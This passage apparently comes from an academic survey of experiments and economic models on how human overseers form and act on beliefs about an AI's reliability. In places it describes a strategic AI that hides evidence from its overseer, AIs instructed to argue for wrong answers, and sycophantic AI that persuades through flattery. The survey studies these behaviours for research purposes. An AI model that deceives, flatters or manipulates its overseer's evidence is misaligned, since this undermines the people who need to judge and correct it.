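Radiologists may also rely on AI more as they gain experience with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. This suggests that radiologists' under-weighting of AI findings can shrink, but it does not show that they learned to allow for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their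 own. If they trusted the AI more but still treated its evidence as independent, they would double-count the shared evidence more than before.

### Why accuracy figures do not reveal overlap

The radiologists in the experiment had seen figures on the AI's accuracy, a comparison with other radiologists and 50 examples of its predictions, and they knew that it used only the X-ray. But how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the overseer's depends on the overseer as well as the AI. The developer may know what data the AI uses without knowing what a particular radiologist notices. The radiologist knows what she noticed, but not which features of the image produced the prediction.

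Better information about the AI's accuracy may not change how the overseer should use a particular report. Kong and colleagues show this for an AI whose stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Each stated probability already reflects how strong the AI's evidence is. If the overseer knows that the AI is calibrated but thinks its reports are independent of her own evidence, learning its overall accuracy does not change the weight she gives them.

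Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a related limit on combining calibrated predictions. If a rule for combining them never does worse than the least accurate source, however the sources are related, it must essentially always follow the same source, except when another is completely certain. Doing better requires information about how the sources' predictions are related.

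A common prior in an equilibrium model includes the joint distribution of the signals, which is how often each combination of the overseer's evidence and the AI's occurs in each state of the world. Without a common prior, the overseer and the developer can agree about her accuracy, the AI's accuracy and how common a disease is, but still disagree about the joint distribution. If she is certain that the signals are independent when they are not, her model is misspecified, because it gives the true joint distribution zero probability.

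The radiologists' results fit the prediction based on this mistaken belief, but Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists held it or did not update by Bayes' rule.

Testing for the belief would require asking the overseer how often she expects the AI to be right on the cases she gets wrong. Suppose she and the AI are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally common. If their errors are independent, the AI is right on 80% of the questions she gets wrong, and an answer they agree on is right about 94% of the time. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the AI is never right when she is wrong, and an answer they agree on is right only 80% of the time. An overseer who needs to be 90% sure before acting should act on their agreement in the first case but not in the second.

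## Do overseers act on their own beliefs, and which prediction fits better?

The subjective-belief prediction assumes that an overseer acts on her beliefs, such as how often she expects the AI to be right when she is wrong. Economists have tested this assumption mostly in games between people. Players choose the best response to their own stated beliefs 50% to 90% of the time, depending on the game. Experiments with AI show that beliefs affect reliance, but they do not show whether beliefs predict it better than a common-prior equilibrium does.

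### How the test works

The researcher asks each person to state a belief, calculates the best action given that belief and the payoffs, and checks whether the person took it. The researcher also solves for the equilibrium under a common prior and compares that prediction with the same choices.

People may answer carelessly unless they are rewarded for accuracy. Many recent experiments use the binarized scoring rule, under which the stated belief and the actual outcome determine the chance of winning a fixed prize. Suppose an overseer reports a probability r that the AI is right. Her chance of winning is 1 − (1 − r)² if the AI is right and 1 − r² if it is wrong. If she believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives her a 79% chance of winning, while reporting 0.5 gives 75% and reporting 1 gives 70%. Older experiments often paid the score itself in money, but then honest reporting is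 the best choice only for risk-neutral people.

Paying for both beliefs and decisions also lets an overseer hedge. She could accept the AI's work but report a low probability that it is right, so that she earns something either way. Researchers can prevent this by paying for the belief in one randomly chosen round and for the decision in another.

We can tell which prediction is better only from cases where the two differ. Suppose an overseer needs a belief of at least 0.7 to accept the AI's work, and the equilibrium model predicts that she will accept it. If she states a belief of 0.8, both predictions are that she accepts. If she states 0.6, the equilibrium prediction is still that she accepts, but the prediction based on her stated belief is that she refuses.

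### Best responses in games between people

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 two-person games, each with three actions per player, and state how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each action. On average, players failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Their stated beliefs also implied deeper strategic thinking than their actions did. Even after allowing for random mistakes in their statistical model, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker rejected the hypothesis that the actions and stated beliefs reflected the same view of the game.

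Later experiments have found somewhat more consistency. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, list seven earlier studies with consistency rates from 52% to 89%, and found about 68% in their own experiment. Rey-Biel, in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found 67%. Helping people think before they choose may not be enough to make their choices match their beliefs. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, structured how players deliberated, but only just over half of the choices fit the players' stated values and beliefs.

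Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, used simpler games with two actions per player. One player wins if the two choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The player who wants them to differ earns the same prize for either mismatch, so she only has to judge which of the opponent's actions is more likely. The player who wants them to match earns more from one match than from the other, so her threshold belief differs from 50%, ranging from 20% to 95% across the six games.

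| Experiment | Actions available | Best responses to stated beliefs | Rate if people chose at random | Share of the distance from random to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 | 67% | 33% | 51% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 25% | 57% |
| Friedman and Ward, unequal prizes | 2 | 64% | 50% | 28% |
| Friedman and Ward, equal prizes | 2 | 85% | 50% | 70% |

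The last column adjusts for chance, since a person who clicks at random in a game with two actions looks consistent half the time. By this measure, the players with unequal prizes did no better than the players in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's study. An overseer also chooses between two actions, accepting or overriding, and her threshold is usually not 50%, so her consistency may be closer to 64% than to 85%.

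### Beliefs that change from one minute to the next

Some of this inconsistency arises because people's beliefs change. Friedman and Ward asked 110 students for their beliefs about the same games five times each, with no new information in between. A typical student's highest and lowest answers for a game were 23 percentage points apart. The students' actions tended to change along with their stated beliefs, so careless reporting cannot explain all of this variation.

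The researchers then used a statistical model to separate noise in beliefs from noise in actions. An overseer has noisy beliefs if she thinks the AI has an 80% chance of being right and a minute later thinks it has a 65% chance. She has noisy actions if she sometimes rejects its work even though she thinks it has an 80% chance of being right. Leaving out either source of noise made the model's predictions worse by about the same amount.

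Wolff and Folli propose that people hold a range of possible beliefs and draw one from it whenever they need a number. Suppose an overseer's draws are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.65 and 0.85, and her threshold for accepting is 0.7, so three quarters of her draws favour accepting. If she makes one draw for her report and another for her decision, the two agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A researcher would count more than a third of her decisions as inconsistent, although each was the best response to the number she had in mind at that moment. If her draws ranged from 0.75 to 0.95, she would never appear inconsistent, because every draw would favour accepting.

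The researchers' evidence supports this account. When they asked people to state the same belief again after a seven-second pause, many gave a different answer. People who were less certain of their beliefs also acted on them less consistently, even after the researchers controlled for how much they stood to lose from a mistake.

Wolff and Folli had expected that more information would make people's choices more consistent with their stated beliefs. In their first experiment, they showed 55 participants up to 360 past choices by their opponents, but this made no difference to consistency on average. Participants seemed to become more certain when the information fit their expectations and less certain when it contradicted them. The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the data, then tested it in two further experiments. If it also holds for AI advice, an accuracy figure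 that surprises an overseer could at first make her decisions less consistent with her stated beliefs.

### Does asking for beliefs change behaviour?

Asking people about their beliefs can make them think about something they would otherwise have ignored. Friedman and Ward found that players with unequal prizes became less likely to go for the larger prize once they had to state their beliefs. Another 54 students played the same number of rounds without being asked about their beliefs, and their behaviour did not change.

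In *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, Rutström and Wilcox (2008) found the same pattern in a game that pairs of players repeated 36 times. One player could win 19 with one action but only 1 with the other, while the opponent's possible prizes were equal. Paying for stated beliefs changed only the first player's behaviour. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that a large prize attracts people automatically and that being asked about their beliefs makes them deliberate.

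Other studies, including Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's, have found little or no effect. In a study of AI advice, *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) moved their questions about people's prior beliefs from after the task to before it, and the answers did not differ significantly. This suggests that using the AI had not distorted people's reports of their earlier beliefs, but it does not show whether the questions changed how much they relied on the AI. That risk is probably greatest for overseers who would otherwise accept recommendations out of habit, since the question might make them stop and think.

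Rutström and Wilcox also estimated each player's beliefs from the opponent's past moves, and found that these estimates could predict choices better than the beliefs players stated. They point out that people may not have direct access to the beliefs that guide them, so a stated belief may also be only an estimate.

### When equilibrium predicts better

Rey-Biel tested both predictions on the same choices, in ten games that people played once each. Equilibrium predicted 70.2% of the actions, and the best response to stated beliefs predicted 67.2%. An earlier version, *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, covers 80 students who played ten games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Equilibrium predicted about 80% of their actions, and the best response to stated beliefs predicted 73%.

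Since these two figures add up to more than 100%, at least 53% of the actions must have fit both predictions. The lead of about 7 points is the difference between the share of actions that only equilibrium predicted and the share that only the stated beliefs predicted.

The equilibrium prediction fit well even though the players did not hold equilibrium beliefs. On average, they expected 58% of opponents to play the equilibrium action, but about 80% did. One reason for the good fit may be that in games of this kind, the equilibrium action is also the safest, since it has the highest worst-case payoff. A cautious player can find it without predicting what the opponent will do.

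An overseer and an AI are seldom in this position, because both can gain when she accepts good work. In other games, equilibrium has predicted behavior much less accurately. The earlier version cites an experiment in which it predicted only 11% to 28% of actions. The success of equilibrium in Rey-Biel's games is therefore weak evidence that it would predict reliance on AI.

### Delegating to an AI

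*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports an experiment in which 240 US adults made 7,200 choices between answering a question themselves and letting an AI answer it. Each person completed ten questions in each of three tasks. The researchers wrote the AI's answers in advance so that it was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel-planning questions and 90% of the questions about pictures. After every question, participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one, even if they had not delegated. They then stated how likely they thought the AI was to get the next question right and how confident they were in themselves.

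People delegated more when they thought the AI was more accurate and less when they were more confident in themselves. In a model with both measures, each additional 10 points of believed AI accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and each additional 10 points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. If people simply compared the two numbers, the log-odds coefficients would be equal and opposite. They are 1.92 and −1.54, which is close to that given their margins of error.

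However, participants were far from strict in following their beliefs. Someone who would otherwise delegate half the time would delegate only about 59% of the time if her belief in the AI rose by 20 points. A person who always chose the option she believed was better would switch from never delegating to always delegating as soon as she rated the AI above herself. The gradual change could come from noisy beliefs, noisy actions or a preference for doing the work oneself. The researchers report how strongly beliefs predict delegation, but not how often participants chose the option they believed was better. They also describe a performance bonus but no separate payment for accurate beliefs.

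#### Half-sized revisions

To judge how fast people learned, the researchers inferred how firmly each person held her initial belief from how far she said one right or wrong answer would move it. Suppose she starts at 60% and says she would move to 64% after a right answer or 54% after a wrong one. A Bayesian who moved this far would be giving her initial belief the weight of nine earlier observations. A right answer would then be the tenth observation and would close a tenth of the 40-point gap to 100%, raising her belief by 4 points. Each later observation should move her a little less.

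On average, participants moved in the right direction but only 52% as far as this calculation requires. In the example, the belief would rise by about 2 points instead of 4. The benchmark comes from each person's own answers, so a strong initial belief does not by itself count as an error. But those answers probably contain random error too, which would make people look slower to learn than they are, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.

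#### Beliefs that carry over

Participants who ended one task 10 points more optimistic about the AI began the next about 3 points more optimistic. Some of this link could arise because some people are consistently more optimistic than others. But in a model without the previous belief, the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting belief, which suggests that experience carried over as well.

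The researchers treat any carryover as a departure from rationality because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, since participants knew they were using the same AI and could reasonably have thought that skill at one task made skill at another more likely. Carryover is still a practical risk, because an overseer who has watched an AI answer picture questions well may expect too much of it on grammar.

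People's beliefs also differed before they saw any of the AI's answers. Their starting belief was about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. A model that gives everyone the same belief would not capture this difference, unless the modeller had also measured people's earlier experience with other AI systems.

### Beliefs about one's own ability

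An overseer's decision to rely on an AI depends as much on her estimate of her own accuracy as on her estimate of the AI's. Suppose two people are each right 60% of the time, and both know that the AI is right 75% of the time. One knows her own accuracy, so she follows the AI and improves by 15 percentage points. The other thinks she is right 80% of the time, so she keeps her own answers and stays at 60%.

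In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 732 people, who judged ages from 160 photographs as in the earlier age experiment. Some participants saw an AI's probability estimate in half the rounds. The researchers used the other rounds to measure ability (the share of correct judgements) and calibration (how close a person's average confidence comes to that share). They paid participants for their reported beliefs using the binarized scoring rule.

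Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 20% more from the AI. Well-calibrated people with low ability gained the most. Caplin and colleagues estimate that if everyone were perfectly calibrated, the AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak performers nearly twice as much as it did. The researchers did not assign calibration at random, so people with better calibration may have used the AI better for other reasons, such as paying more attention.

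This is evidence that people's mistaken beliefs about themselves reduce the benefits of AI, as the subjective-belief approach implies. It does not directly test best response, because participants reported probabilities and did not have to accept or reject anything.

### Playing against language models

People also change their behaviour in a game when they learn that their opponents are AI systems. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play in groups of three, each choosing a number from 0 to 100. The player closest to two thirds of the group's average won. If everyone expects the others to aim below the average, and to expect the same of everyone else, the only stable choice, or equilibrium, is zero.

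| | Against two people | Against ChatGPT and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice | 29 | 23 |
| Share choosing zero | 4.2% | 15.3% |

Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six explained that the models could reason their way to it, and four said they expected the models to cooperate. Both models (early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, 3.5 and 2 respectively) chose 50. The students who expected equilibrium play were therefore wrong about their opponents, but everyone who chose zero still won, because any number below 50 would have beaten two opponents who chose 50.

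The students always played against people first, so some of the change may come from having more time to think. In three of the four sessions, they had already played several similar games before the relevant round against people. In those sessions the averages differed by only 4 points, which could easily be due to chance, and the evidence for more zeros was also weaker. The researchers learned what students expected from the models only through explanations written after the choice. Students were not paid for these explanations and may have written them to justify their choices.

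The experiment also tested whether students could calculate a best response separately from whether they acted on their own beliefs. When the researchers told students what eight opponents had chosen, 82% picked a winning number. But in a two-person version of the game, only 24% made a choice consistent with their own stated beliefs. The tasks were not equally hard, since many people fail to see that the lower number always wins in the two-person version. Even so, an overseer who can work out the right decision when told the AI's accuracy may not do so when she has to estimate it herself.

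### What acceptance rates alone cannot show

Suppose 80 of 100 overseers accept a faulty recommendation from an AI that is right 60% of the time. The overseers should do the task themselves, because 60% is below the usual 70% threshold for relying on the AI. At least three explanations fit this acceptance rate.

| What the overseers believe | Why 80 of them accept | What would reduce acceptance |
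|---|---|---|
| 80 think the AI is right 85% of the time, and 20 think 60% | They act on their beliefs | Telling them the true accuracy |
| All correctly think 60% | 80 expect a penalty of 2 for overriding, which lowers their threshold to 50% | Removing the penalty |
| All correctly think 60% | 80 accept without consulting their beliefs | Getting them to think before they decide |

The overseers in the first two rows all choose the best response to their beliefs, and those in the third row who accept do not. A researcher could tell the first row from the other two by measuring beliefs, and could tell all three apart by also varying the penalty.

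Measures of how far people move towards advice have the same limitation. Fu and Hanaki asked people what share of a news article a human had written, and calculated how far each person's final answer moved towards the advice they received. Participants moved further towards advice from ChatGPT than towards advice from other participants. Fu and Hanaki had also measured prior beliefs about each source, so they could show that people relied more on the sources they trusted. Following the advice improved accuracy mainly when the advice was good.

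### An experiment that would compare the two predictions

The delegation experiment and the experiment by Caplin and colleagues measured beliefs, but the AI in each had no objective of its own, so there was no strategic AI behaviour for an equilibrium to predict. The guessing game has a clear equilibrium, but Barak and Costa-Gomes did not pay students to state what they expected from the models. Arghal and colleagues compared the equilibrium and belief-based predictions, but for a language model in the AI's role.

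A similar test of human overseers could use the last task of the Confidence Game. The experimenter would tell participants that 40% of the AIs are honest, that 60% of tasks are easy, and that strategic AIs earn a fee whenever someone accepts their work. After a high report, each participant would estimate how likely the work is to be right and decide whether to accept it, with separate payments for the estimate and the decision.

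The two predictions differ when payoffs change slightly. With a threshold of 0.7, there is an equilibrium in which overseers accept high reports, because these lead to success about 73% of the time. If the task becomes half a point easier for an overseer to do herself, her threshold rises to 0.75 and she refuses in every equilibrium. Under the subjective-belief prediction, only people whose beliefs lie between 0.70 and 0.75 should change their decision. Someone who puts the chance of success at 0.85 should accept in both conditions, and someone who puts it at 0.6 should refuse in both.

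Suppose 200 participants face the lower threshold and see a high report. Of these, 140 state beliefs above 0.7, and 119 of them accept. The other 60 state beliefs below 0.7, and 39 of them refuse while 21 accept. Stated beliefs predict 158 decisions correctly (119 + 39). The equilibrium predicts that everyone accepts, which is correct for 140 decisions (119 + 21). The difference comes from the 60 participants for whom the two predictions disagree.

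Several precautions follow from the earlier experiments:

- Some participants should make the decision without stating a belief, so that the researchers can see whether the question changes behaviour.
- Everyone else should state the same belief twice, so that the researchers can estimate how much inconsistency comes from noise in beliefs.
- The researchers should choose the equilibrium in advance, because with the lower threshold there is also one in which overseers refuse everything.
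- Both predictions should allow for random mistakes in the same way. In one of Friedman and Ward's games, equilibrium models with noise in either beliefs or actions allowed 15% of all possible outcomes, but a model with both allowed 51%. Without data on beliefs, such a flexible model would be hard to refute.

A second group could play the same game without learning what share of the AIs are honest. If the equilibrium predicted the first group's decisions well but not the second's, the assumption of a shared prior would be the likely problem. If it failed in both groups while participants' stated beliefs predicted their decisions well, the participants would probably also have wrong expectations about how a strategic AI behaves. If neither predicted decisions well, people may often decide whether to rely on an AI without consulting their beliefs about it.

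## Why can wrong beliefs about an AI survive experience?

An overseer's beliefs about an AI affect when she relies on it, and so what she can learn about it. If she does a task herself, she doesn't find out whether the AI would have got it right, and she may not find out if she accepts its work unchecked. Even if she sees every outcome, her beliefs can stay wrong if she doesn't consider the true account of how the AI works to be possible.

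### When behaviour hides the evidence

The overseer in the earlier example, who believes that an 80% accurate AI succeeds only 60% of the time, does every task herself. After 1,000 tasks, she has given up about 1,000 points and seen nothing that contradicts her belief.

Wrong beliefs can survive experience in a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player's strategy is best given her beliefs, and her beliefs are correct about the consequences of every action she takes, but they can be wrong about actions she never takes. In a Nash equilibrium, she would have to be right about those too. According to Formenti's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), Pierpaolo Battigalli introduced the idea in 1987 as "conjectural equilibrium", and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced it independently in 1993.

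If the overseer sees how accepted work turns out, only overly pessimistic beliefs can survive in this way, so experience corrects over-reliance but can leave under-reliance in place. Suppose the AI succeeds 60% of the time and she believes it succeeds 80% of the time. She accepts its work expecting 7 points per task, earns about 5, and soon learns that her estimate was too high.

Over-reliance can survive if she discovers errors only by checking. Suppose a check costs 1 point, as before, and she believes that the AI errs 10% of the time when it really errs 30% of the time. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above one in six, so she accepts everything unchecked. She expects 8 points per task, but the true average is 6, and checking first would give her 6.8. She would notice the shortfall if she saw her own payoffs, so this pattern lasts only if the damage appears much later or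 falls on someone else, such as a client. (A strategic AI can also hide the evidence on purpose, by getting her to reject work it expects to fail.)

#### What a trial costs

The pessimistic overseer won't try the AI if she considers only the current task, because she expects 5 points from each trial instead of her usual 6. But trying it could change her mind. Suppose her 60% comes from thinking there is a one-third chance that the AI succeeds 80% of the time and a two-thirds chance that it succeeds 50% of the time. Three successes in a row would then raise her estimate just above the threshold of 0.7.

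An overseer who looks ahead may test the AI before deciding whether to rely on it. If she plans a trial of 20 tasks, she expects to lose 20 points during the trial, and she should keep using the AI only if it gets at least 15 tasks right. A good AI passes this test about 80% of the time, and a bad one about 2% of the time. Allowing for the chance that she rejects a good AI or keeps a bad one, she expects to gain about 0.24 points on each later task, so the trial is worthwhile only if at least 84 tasks follow. If fewer follow, it can be rational for her to skip the trial, even though this leaves a wrong belief about the AI uncorrected.

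### When her model leaves out the truth

Trying the AI helps only if the overseer can interpret the results. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) describes an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. A student's performances vary by chance, so a better one usually follows a bad one. The instructor overlooks this and concludes that criticism works.

An overseer who rewrites her instructions after each below-average answer from an AI could wrongly conclude that rewriting helps. If the quality of each answer is independent of the others and follows a bell curve with a fixed average, the next answer will be about 0.8 standard deviations better on average, whatever she writes. After an above-average answer, she changes nothing, and the next one will be worse by the same amount on average. Even though she sees every outcome, each month of records strengthens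 her mistaken belief.

Berk-Nash equilibrium covers such cases. The overseer has a model with several versions, which might differ in how able the AI is or how much rewriting helps. Each version, θ, gives a probability to every consequence of every action. If no version gives the true probabilities, the model is misspecified. The measure of how badly a version fits what she sees is

K(σ, θ) = Σ p(s) · σ(x | s) · E[ ln( Q(y | s, x) / Q_θ(y | s, x) ) ].

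The sum runs over every possible signal s and action x. Her strategy, σ, gives the probability σ(x | s) that she takes action x after signal s, and p(s) is the probability of that signal. Q is the true probability of the consequence y, Q_θ is its probability under version θ, and E is the average over consequences, weighted by their true probabilities. K is zero if the version gives the right probabilities for everything she sees, and it rises as the fit gets worse.

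Her behaviour is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is best given her beliefs and those beliefs give positive probability only to the versions with the lowest K. In a game with several players, this must hold for each of them. Because K depends on σ, her behaviour helps determine which version fits best, and actions she never takes have no weight in K. If her model includes the truth, every Berk-Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming.

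The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Each observation multiplies the odds between two versions by the ratio of its probabilities under them, so over many observations belief shifts to the version with the lower K. A perfectly Bayesian overseer can therefore become certain of a false version. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players who learn this way settle into stable behaviour, that behaviour is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

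### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, study a misspecified model that many people seem to hold. In this model, an AI has a single level of ability, and the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the AI. A failure on an easy task is then strong evidence of low ability, and a success on a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. The degree of projection, λ, measures how far someone judges difficulty for the AI by difficulty for people:

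perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI.

To test for projection, they collected 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from international school tests, measured how often adults got each one wrong, and gave the same questions to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, and a question's difficulty for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would get it right.

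In the main experiment, 911 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of answering particular questions correctly, and another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. The first group's mean estimate, 80%, was almost exactly right. But their estimates ranged from about 90% on the easiest questions to about 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated ChatGPT on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who got a question wrong, estimates fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 7 for a person.

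People also learned from examples as the model predicts. Each participant saw ChatGPT's result on one question and then revised an estimate for another. The fitted effects imply that seeing ChatGPT succeed on a typical hard question raised estimates by about 13 points more than seeing it succeed on an easy one, and that seeing it fail on an easy question lowered them by about 5 points more than seeing it fail on a hard one.

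ChatGPT 3.5 is out of date, and current models would get nearly all of these questions right. The lasting finding is about how people form expectations, which mislead them only where what is hard for an AI differs from what is hard for people. Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection irrational, since a new user knows little about an AI and most models learn from human writing.

#### All or nothing

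Projection strongly affects decisions about where to use an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux consider a firm that has easy and hard tasks and can assign each type to people or to the AI. In one of their experiments, people succeeded on 78% of easy tasks and 23% of hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both. With these success rates, the firm should use the AI only for the hard tasks.

Suppose the firm projects fully (λ = 1) and believes success follows the logistic curve common in educational testing. It then expects the odds of success on an easy task to be about 12 times the odds on a hard one, for both the AI and people.

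| Tasks the AI does | Expected successes on 10 easy and 10 hard tasks | Success rates the firm infers for the AI (easy, hard) | What the firm does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 14.4 | 96%, 66% | Gives it the easy tasks too |
| Easy only | 8.9 | 66%, 14% | Stops using it |
| All | 13.2 | 90%, 42% | Continues |
| None | 10.1 | Possibly 60%, 11% | Continues |

If the firm starts with the best arrangement, it sees the AI succeed on 66% of hard tasks, where people manage 23%. It concludes that the AI would succeed on 96% of easy tasks and assigns it those as well. The AI then succeeds on only 66% of them, and no version of the firm's model fits both results. The version with 96% on easy tasks and 66% on hard ones has a K of about 0.23, as does the version in which the AI is exactly as able as people. The best fit is 90% on easy tasks and 42% on hard ones, with a K of about 0.16. The AI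 still looks better than people at both, so the firm keeps using it for everything.

The first version of the paper (June 2024) shows, as a general result, that using AI for only one of the two types is never a Berk-Nash equilibrium, even when it is the most profitable choice. The February 2025 version keeps this result for full projection and adds that using no AI is always an equilibrium, because the firm then sees nothing that could correct its pessimism. With partial projection, the most profitable choice can be stable, as it is in the example above if λ is below about 0.24.

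Dreyfuss and Raux also show that a firm that projects will adopt an improving AI too late and then use it too widely. Suppose an early system succeeds on 66% of hard tasks but only 30% of easy ones. If the firm tries it on everything, it gets 9.6 successes, compared with 10.1 for people, so it concludes that the AI is less able than people and drops it. If the AI's success rate on easy tasks rises to 36%, the total becomes 10.2, and the firm uses the AI for everything, even the easy tasks, on which people succeed more than twice as often.

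#### Changing how the AI looks

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether weaker projection leads to better choices by presenting the same AI in two ways. Some participants saw "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo, while others saw a "black box" described in impersonal terms. Each participant assigned 60 practice problems to the AI or a person and saw the result of each assignment, then decided which of the two should do each type of problem.

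Among 117 participants who knew which problems were at grade-school and high-school level, 34% of those who met Morgan used it for everything, compared with 15% of those who saw the black box. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for people's lower expectations of the black box. In an earlier sample of 309 people who did not see the school levels, those who saw the black box were also less likely to use it for everything, but they were no more likely to choose the best arrangement. The researchers think many people in this sample misjudged which problems were hard for people.

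This supports the idea that human-like presentation encourages projection. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because most people who met Morgan did not use it for everything, and the practice phase was short.

#### Parents and a chatbot

In the practice phase, participants had to keep choosing between the AI and a person, but a real user can leave after a bad answer. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer that people have already approved, so it typically fails by giving a good answer to a different question.

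The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. Half the participants saw useless answers that reflected a misunderstanding a person might have, such as telling a parent who asked for the best brand of car seat where to install one. The other half saw equally useless answers that a person would be unlikely to give, such as advice on brands of baby food.

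The stranger failures lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the more human failures did. Among participants who did not already know the website, 39% of those who saw the stranger failures then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones. Over the next three weeks, 0.9% of the first group and 3.4% of the second actually used the chatbot, though these percentages represent few people.

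Users generally find Dewey's answers very useful, so many who left would probably have been better off staying. A person with a misspecified model who misreads one strange error may become pessimistic and leave, and then she will not see the good answers that could have changed her mind.

### An overseer who suspects that her model is wrong

The players in Esponda and Pouzo's framework never suspect that all the models they consider are false. Formenti's 2026 master's thesis at ETH Zurich adds this suspicion to self-confirming equilibrium. Players see only part of what happens and regard their models as approximations. They give extra weight to bad possibilities outside those models, but less to those further away. A pattern of play is stable if each player's strategy is best by this cautious standard and she sees nothing that can refute her models.

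Caution of this kind can keep an overseer from an AI even if her best estimate is right. Suppose she correctly estimates that it succeeds 80% of the time, but values accepting its work at the lowest value of

10p − 1 + 20 × (0.8 − p)²

for any p. The last term is a penalty that makes values of p far from her estimate count for less. The lowest value is 5.75, at p = 0.55, so she does the task herself for 6. She then never collects the record of successes that might have reassured her.

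Formenti proves that more informative feedback leaves fewer stable patterns of behaviour. More caution leaves more of them when two further conditions hold, one of which is that players observe their own payoffs, but it does not always do so.

### Four wrong answers in a row

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much feedback helps real people in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic, probability and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer in some groups and always for the wrong answer in others. On the fifth question, it always argued against the participant's answer.

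Participants with feedback saw the correct answer after every conversation, whether or not they had followed the AI. The table shows how many adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question.

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
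| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

(The first two experiments used GPT-4.5 and had 123 and 128 participants, some of whom worked with an AI that was right half the time. The figures for Experiment 3 cover the 203 of its 420 participants who talked with the AI instead of seeing a one-line hint.)

Without feedback, the AI's record made no detectable difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Experiment 3 is the best evidence because the researchers randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, and used a fifth question that each participant had answered correctly and with great confidence.

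People without feedback had some ability to recognize bad arguments. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the AI disagreed with them, they adopted 81% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. But someone who rejected a wrong answer never learned that she had been right. The disagreement was consistent with either the AI being unreliable or her having made a mistake, and she went on to rely on the AI as much as before.

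Reliance also tended to start high and fall after bad results, instead of building up after good ones. This makes missing feedback more dangerous, because people start with an optimistic belief, and only checking would correct it.

Feedback didn't always stop people from following an AI that had repeatedly been wrong. Suppose an overseer initially thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI is right 80% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is right only 20% of the time. After four errors, she should think it has about a 22% chance of being right on the next question, and if that question has two answers, she should choose the one the AI argues against. But in Experiment 1, 61% of people were persuaded by the AI after it had made four errors. They had been unsure about the fifth question, with an average confidence of about 20%, and the AI's arguments may have influenced them more than its record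 did.

Even with feedback, people who had worked with the consistently wrong AI could not tell why it was wrong. On a seven-point scale, they rated the possibility that it had made mistakes 5.7 on average, and the possibility that someone had told it to mislead them 5.9. Outcomes show how accurate an AI has been, but the overseer of a strategic AI also needs to know how honest it is.

### An AI that agrees with its user

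An AI can also mislead people by agreeing with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), whose work Jones and colleagues discuss, found that people without feedback put more trust in advisers who confidently agreed with them. That is reasonable if the adviser reached the same view independently, but an AI that adopts its user's opinion would earn the same trust. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

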